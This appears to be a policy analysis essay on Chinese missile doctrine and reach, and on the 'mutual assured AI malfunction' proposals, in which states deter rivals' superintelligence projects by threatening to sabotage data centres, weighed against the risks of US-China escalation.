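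If Beijing called Washington to say that a missile was conventional, the call could help more than any pledge, because the president would only have to trust it enough to wait for the impact. China notified the United States before its DF-31B test in 2024, but the Pentagon reports that Beijing has refused a regular arrangement for such notices. Beijing suspended nuclear arms control talks with Washington in April 2024, and late that year the PLA ignored a request for a call from America's most senior officer. A warning would also alert American missile defences, so China would give up some military advantage by sending one.

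### Chinese writing on controlling a war

PLA texts express great confidence that escalation can be managed. According to the Pentagon, Chinese writing on "war control" and "effective control" calls for using every kind of national power to decide when, how fast and how far a conflict grows. Under this doctrine, the PLA should avoid war if it can and otherwise seize the initiative while limiting escalation, cost and duration.

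Seizing the initiative can conflict with moderating escalation, because it may mean hitting hard and early. In texts published since 2022, the PLA leans towards boldness and accepts long-range precision strikes by "elite forces" on targets "in all depths" outside the immediate combat zone. These strikes would be backed by strategic deterrence, which probably means nuclear, cyber and space weapons. The Pentagon takes this as a sign that the PLA is growing more comfortable with conventional escalation, including against the United States.

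China does not publish its top-level military guidelines, so the Pentagon infers its strategy from other texts. The phrase "all depths" could refer to Guam or Hawaii rather than the continental United States, and officers who write boldly about distant strikes may never have to answer for the consequences. The texts are better evidence that the PLA would not rule out striking the continental United States on principle than that it has planned to do so.

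*The strategic-level effects of long-range strike weapons*, an academic article on China's missile doctrine, gives a reason to doubt that China would fire only a few missiles. It finds that Chinese doctrine leaves little room for probing attacks and favours a large early strike on command centres, communications and bases, whereas Russian doctrine allows for a gradual increase in pain that gives the enemy chances to stop. But the article is about a war over Taiwan, where the PLA has thousands of missiles within range. The PLA could not strike the American mainland on that scale with a small stock of DF-27s. A warning strike of the kind PLA authors have described since 2004 would be a more realistic use for them.

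China might also strike civilian sites. The article cites the PLA's 2020 textbook for senior officers, which says missile strikes on political and economic "key targets" can sometimes help to achieve political goals. Other Chinese writings mention power plants and economic centres. However, the article notes that attacks on civilians have rarely worked in the past and have often hardened the enemy's will.

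China would probably use cyberattacks against the American homeland before it used missiles. The Pentagon expects China to try disruptive and destructive cyberattacks early in a conflict, against military networks and logistics as well as civilian targets of political and economic importance. The purpose would be to show resolve and weaken public support for American involvement. By the time a Chinese leader considered firing a DF-27, it might therefore already be less clear whether the homeland was off limits. Even so, a missile strike on Oregon would probably affect American opinion very differently from a cyberattack that shut down a pipeline for a week.

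### Deterring a rival's AI project

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang set out the argument for mutual assured AI malfunction in their 2025 paper *Superintelligence Strategy*. A state that alone controlled superintelligence might quickly develop weapons that overwhelmed its rivals, perhaps even their nuclear deterrents. Because its rivals could not rely on its promises to behave well, they would threaten to sabotage its AI projects, and that threat would keep each state from seeking sole control.

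Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, propose making these threats more orderly. States would tell each other which kinds of AI work alarm them most, especially the use of AI to design better AI without human involvement. They would begin with mild sabotage and increase it in stages, leaving time to negotiate.

In the IAPS review, Delaney ranks the possible attacks from mildest to most severe: cyberattacks, covert sabotage, the assassination of researchers, conventional missile strikes on data centres and power supplies, limited nuclear strikes, and a nuclear explosion high above the country to destroy electronics. Delaney thinks each is much less likely than the one before.

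In the review, Delaney also guesses at how likely the whole argument is to hold. Delaney sees a 70 per cent chance that China expects to lose nearly all its power if the United States alone develops superintelligence. If China does expect this, Delaney puts the chance that Chinese attacks delay American AI by at least six months at 60 per cent, and if they do, the chance that the United States backs down at 60 per cent. Multiplying these gives about 25 per cent. Cyberattacks alone could cause the delay, so the estimate is weak evidence of how likely missile strikes are.

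Critics doubt that the threats would be believed. Wildeford and Delaney argue that the attacks could themselves be deterred, because China's leaders might prefer the risk of American superintelligence to the risk of nuclear war. A missile strike on a data centre would also be more provocative than a cyberattack. They add that no single event would clearly call for a response, as a nuclear launch does. An American company could enlarge its training runs a little at a time without giving China an obvious moment to act. *Refining MAIM*, from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, concludes that the proposal in its current form does not meet the conditions for stable deterrence, which include a clearly communicated red line and a credible commitment to respond.

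Hendrycks and Khoja reply that vague limits can deter, since nobody has taken down the American power grid with a cyberattack even though the United States has never specified exactly what would bring a nuclear response. This is weak evidence, because it is hard to know whether anyone able to do it has wanted to. They argue more convincingly that norms can change. People in 1930 would have thought nuclear deterrence absurd, so bombing a data centre may not remain unthinkable.

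### What distance does to the word "mutual"

China's limited reach leaves a gap in the middle of Delaney's list that the United States does not have. China could hack American data centres or sabotage them covertly, and its nuclear missiles can hit any of them, but its land-based conventional missiles cannot reach the largest campuses.

China's limited conventional options would matter more if American AI companies became much better at stopping hackers and spies. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) warns that the threat of sabotage would then depend on missiles alone, a "dangerously unstable situation" that could end in nuclear escalation. China would have to either threaten a nuclear strike on a campus in Tennessee, which Americans might not believe, or accept that it could not stop the project by force. Better computer security in the United States would therefore give China another reason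 to develop a conventional ICBM. The paper also expects more efficient algorithms and training spread over many sites to eventually make large data centres less necessary, in which case even a missile with enough range would have fewer useful targets.

Distance already gives American data centres much of the protection against China that burying them would, because China's conventional missiles cannot reach a site in, for example, Indiana. Hendrycks and Khoja's argument that AI projects are easy to attack because data centres are too large and hot to hide underground is therefore weaker for a Chinese conventional strike on the United States.

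They also reject the comparison with nuclear retaliation, arguing that a state sabotages a rival's project to stop it, not to punish an attack, much as the United States has acted against Iran's nuclear programme. This answers critics who ask whether retaliation would be certain enough, but it makes reach more important, because the state must be able to damage the project itself, not just some other target it could hit as punishment. The Iranian example is one-sided, because Iran had no means of bombing comparable sites in the United States.

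A further criticism, which Hendrycks and Khoja quote from Iskander Rehman and colleagues at the think tank RAND, is that giving up a project costs about as much as having a rival destroy it. A government might as well try. Suppose a successful project is worth V to the United States, an attack would end it with probability p, and the attack would also cause other harm worth C. If the United States expects an attack, carrying on is worth

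(1 − p)V − C

and giving up is worth nothing. The threat deters only if C is greater than (1 − p)V. With no other harm, carrying on is never worse than giving up. If the attack had a 90 per cent chance of ending the project, the other harm would have to exceed a tenth of the project's value. With a 20 per cent chance, it would have to exceed four-fifths.

The formula leaves out the money a developer would save by giving up and any doubt about whether China would really attack. Hendrycks and Khoja add that a threat can be useful even if it fails to stop a project, because the developer has to spend money on protection and may choose less alarming methods. Still, poor reach makes China's weapons less likely to end an American project, so under the formula China has to threaten more harm elsewhere.

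### Retaliation against American bases in Asia

Deterrence requires only that the attacker expect to lose more than it gains, so China does not need to match an American strike with the same kind of weapon. It can threaten many targets closer to home. *The strategic-level effects of long-range strike weapons* puts the PLA Rocket Force's conventional arsenal at up to 850 launchers and 2,200 missiles. Many of the missiles can reach American bases in Japan, and some can reach Guam. According to the article, the threat of such attacks may discourage an enemy from striking a country's homeland.

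China's missiles can already reach thousands of Americans stationed abroad, which is a strong reply to the argument that it needs weapons that can reach Texas to protect its AI sites. An American president who wanted to bomb a data centre in Inner Mongolia would have to consider the danger to those Americans. Guam might be the most tempting target for China because an attack there would not hit Japanese soil, but it is American territory with a large civilian population as well as military bases.

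Iran responded this way in June 2025, after American bombers hit its nuclear sites. It warned of its attack in advance, then fired missiles at an American air base in Qatar. Nobody died, and a ceasefire soon followed. Iran had retaliated without needing to reach the United States and without forcing Washington to escalate. But Iran was at war again by March 2026.

China might find it harder to keep such a reply small. A missile that killed 200 people at an air base would probably anger Americans more than one that wrecked an empty building in Oregon, even though the base was farther away and a more conventional military target. The academic article also warns of pressure on both sides to fire early. American commanders would want to destroy Chinese launchers before a large salvo, and the PLA would want to use its missiles before it lost them. An exchange over a data centre could therefore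 grow into the regional war both countries have spent years preparing for.

Striking bases in Asia would also do much less to stop an American project. If leaders in Washington believed that superintelligence would give them lasting dominance over China, they might accept losing aircraft and runways on Guam, because an enormous V could outweigh even a large C in the formula.

Delaney expects attacks on American soil to seem less outlandish once China and the United States are already fighting over Taiwan. Firing a DF-27 at the continental United States would no longer start a war by then, though the PLA would have more urgent uses for the missile.
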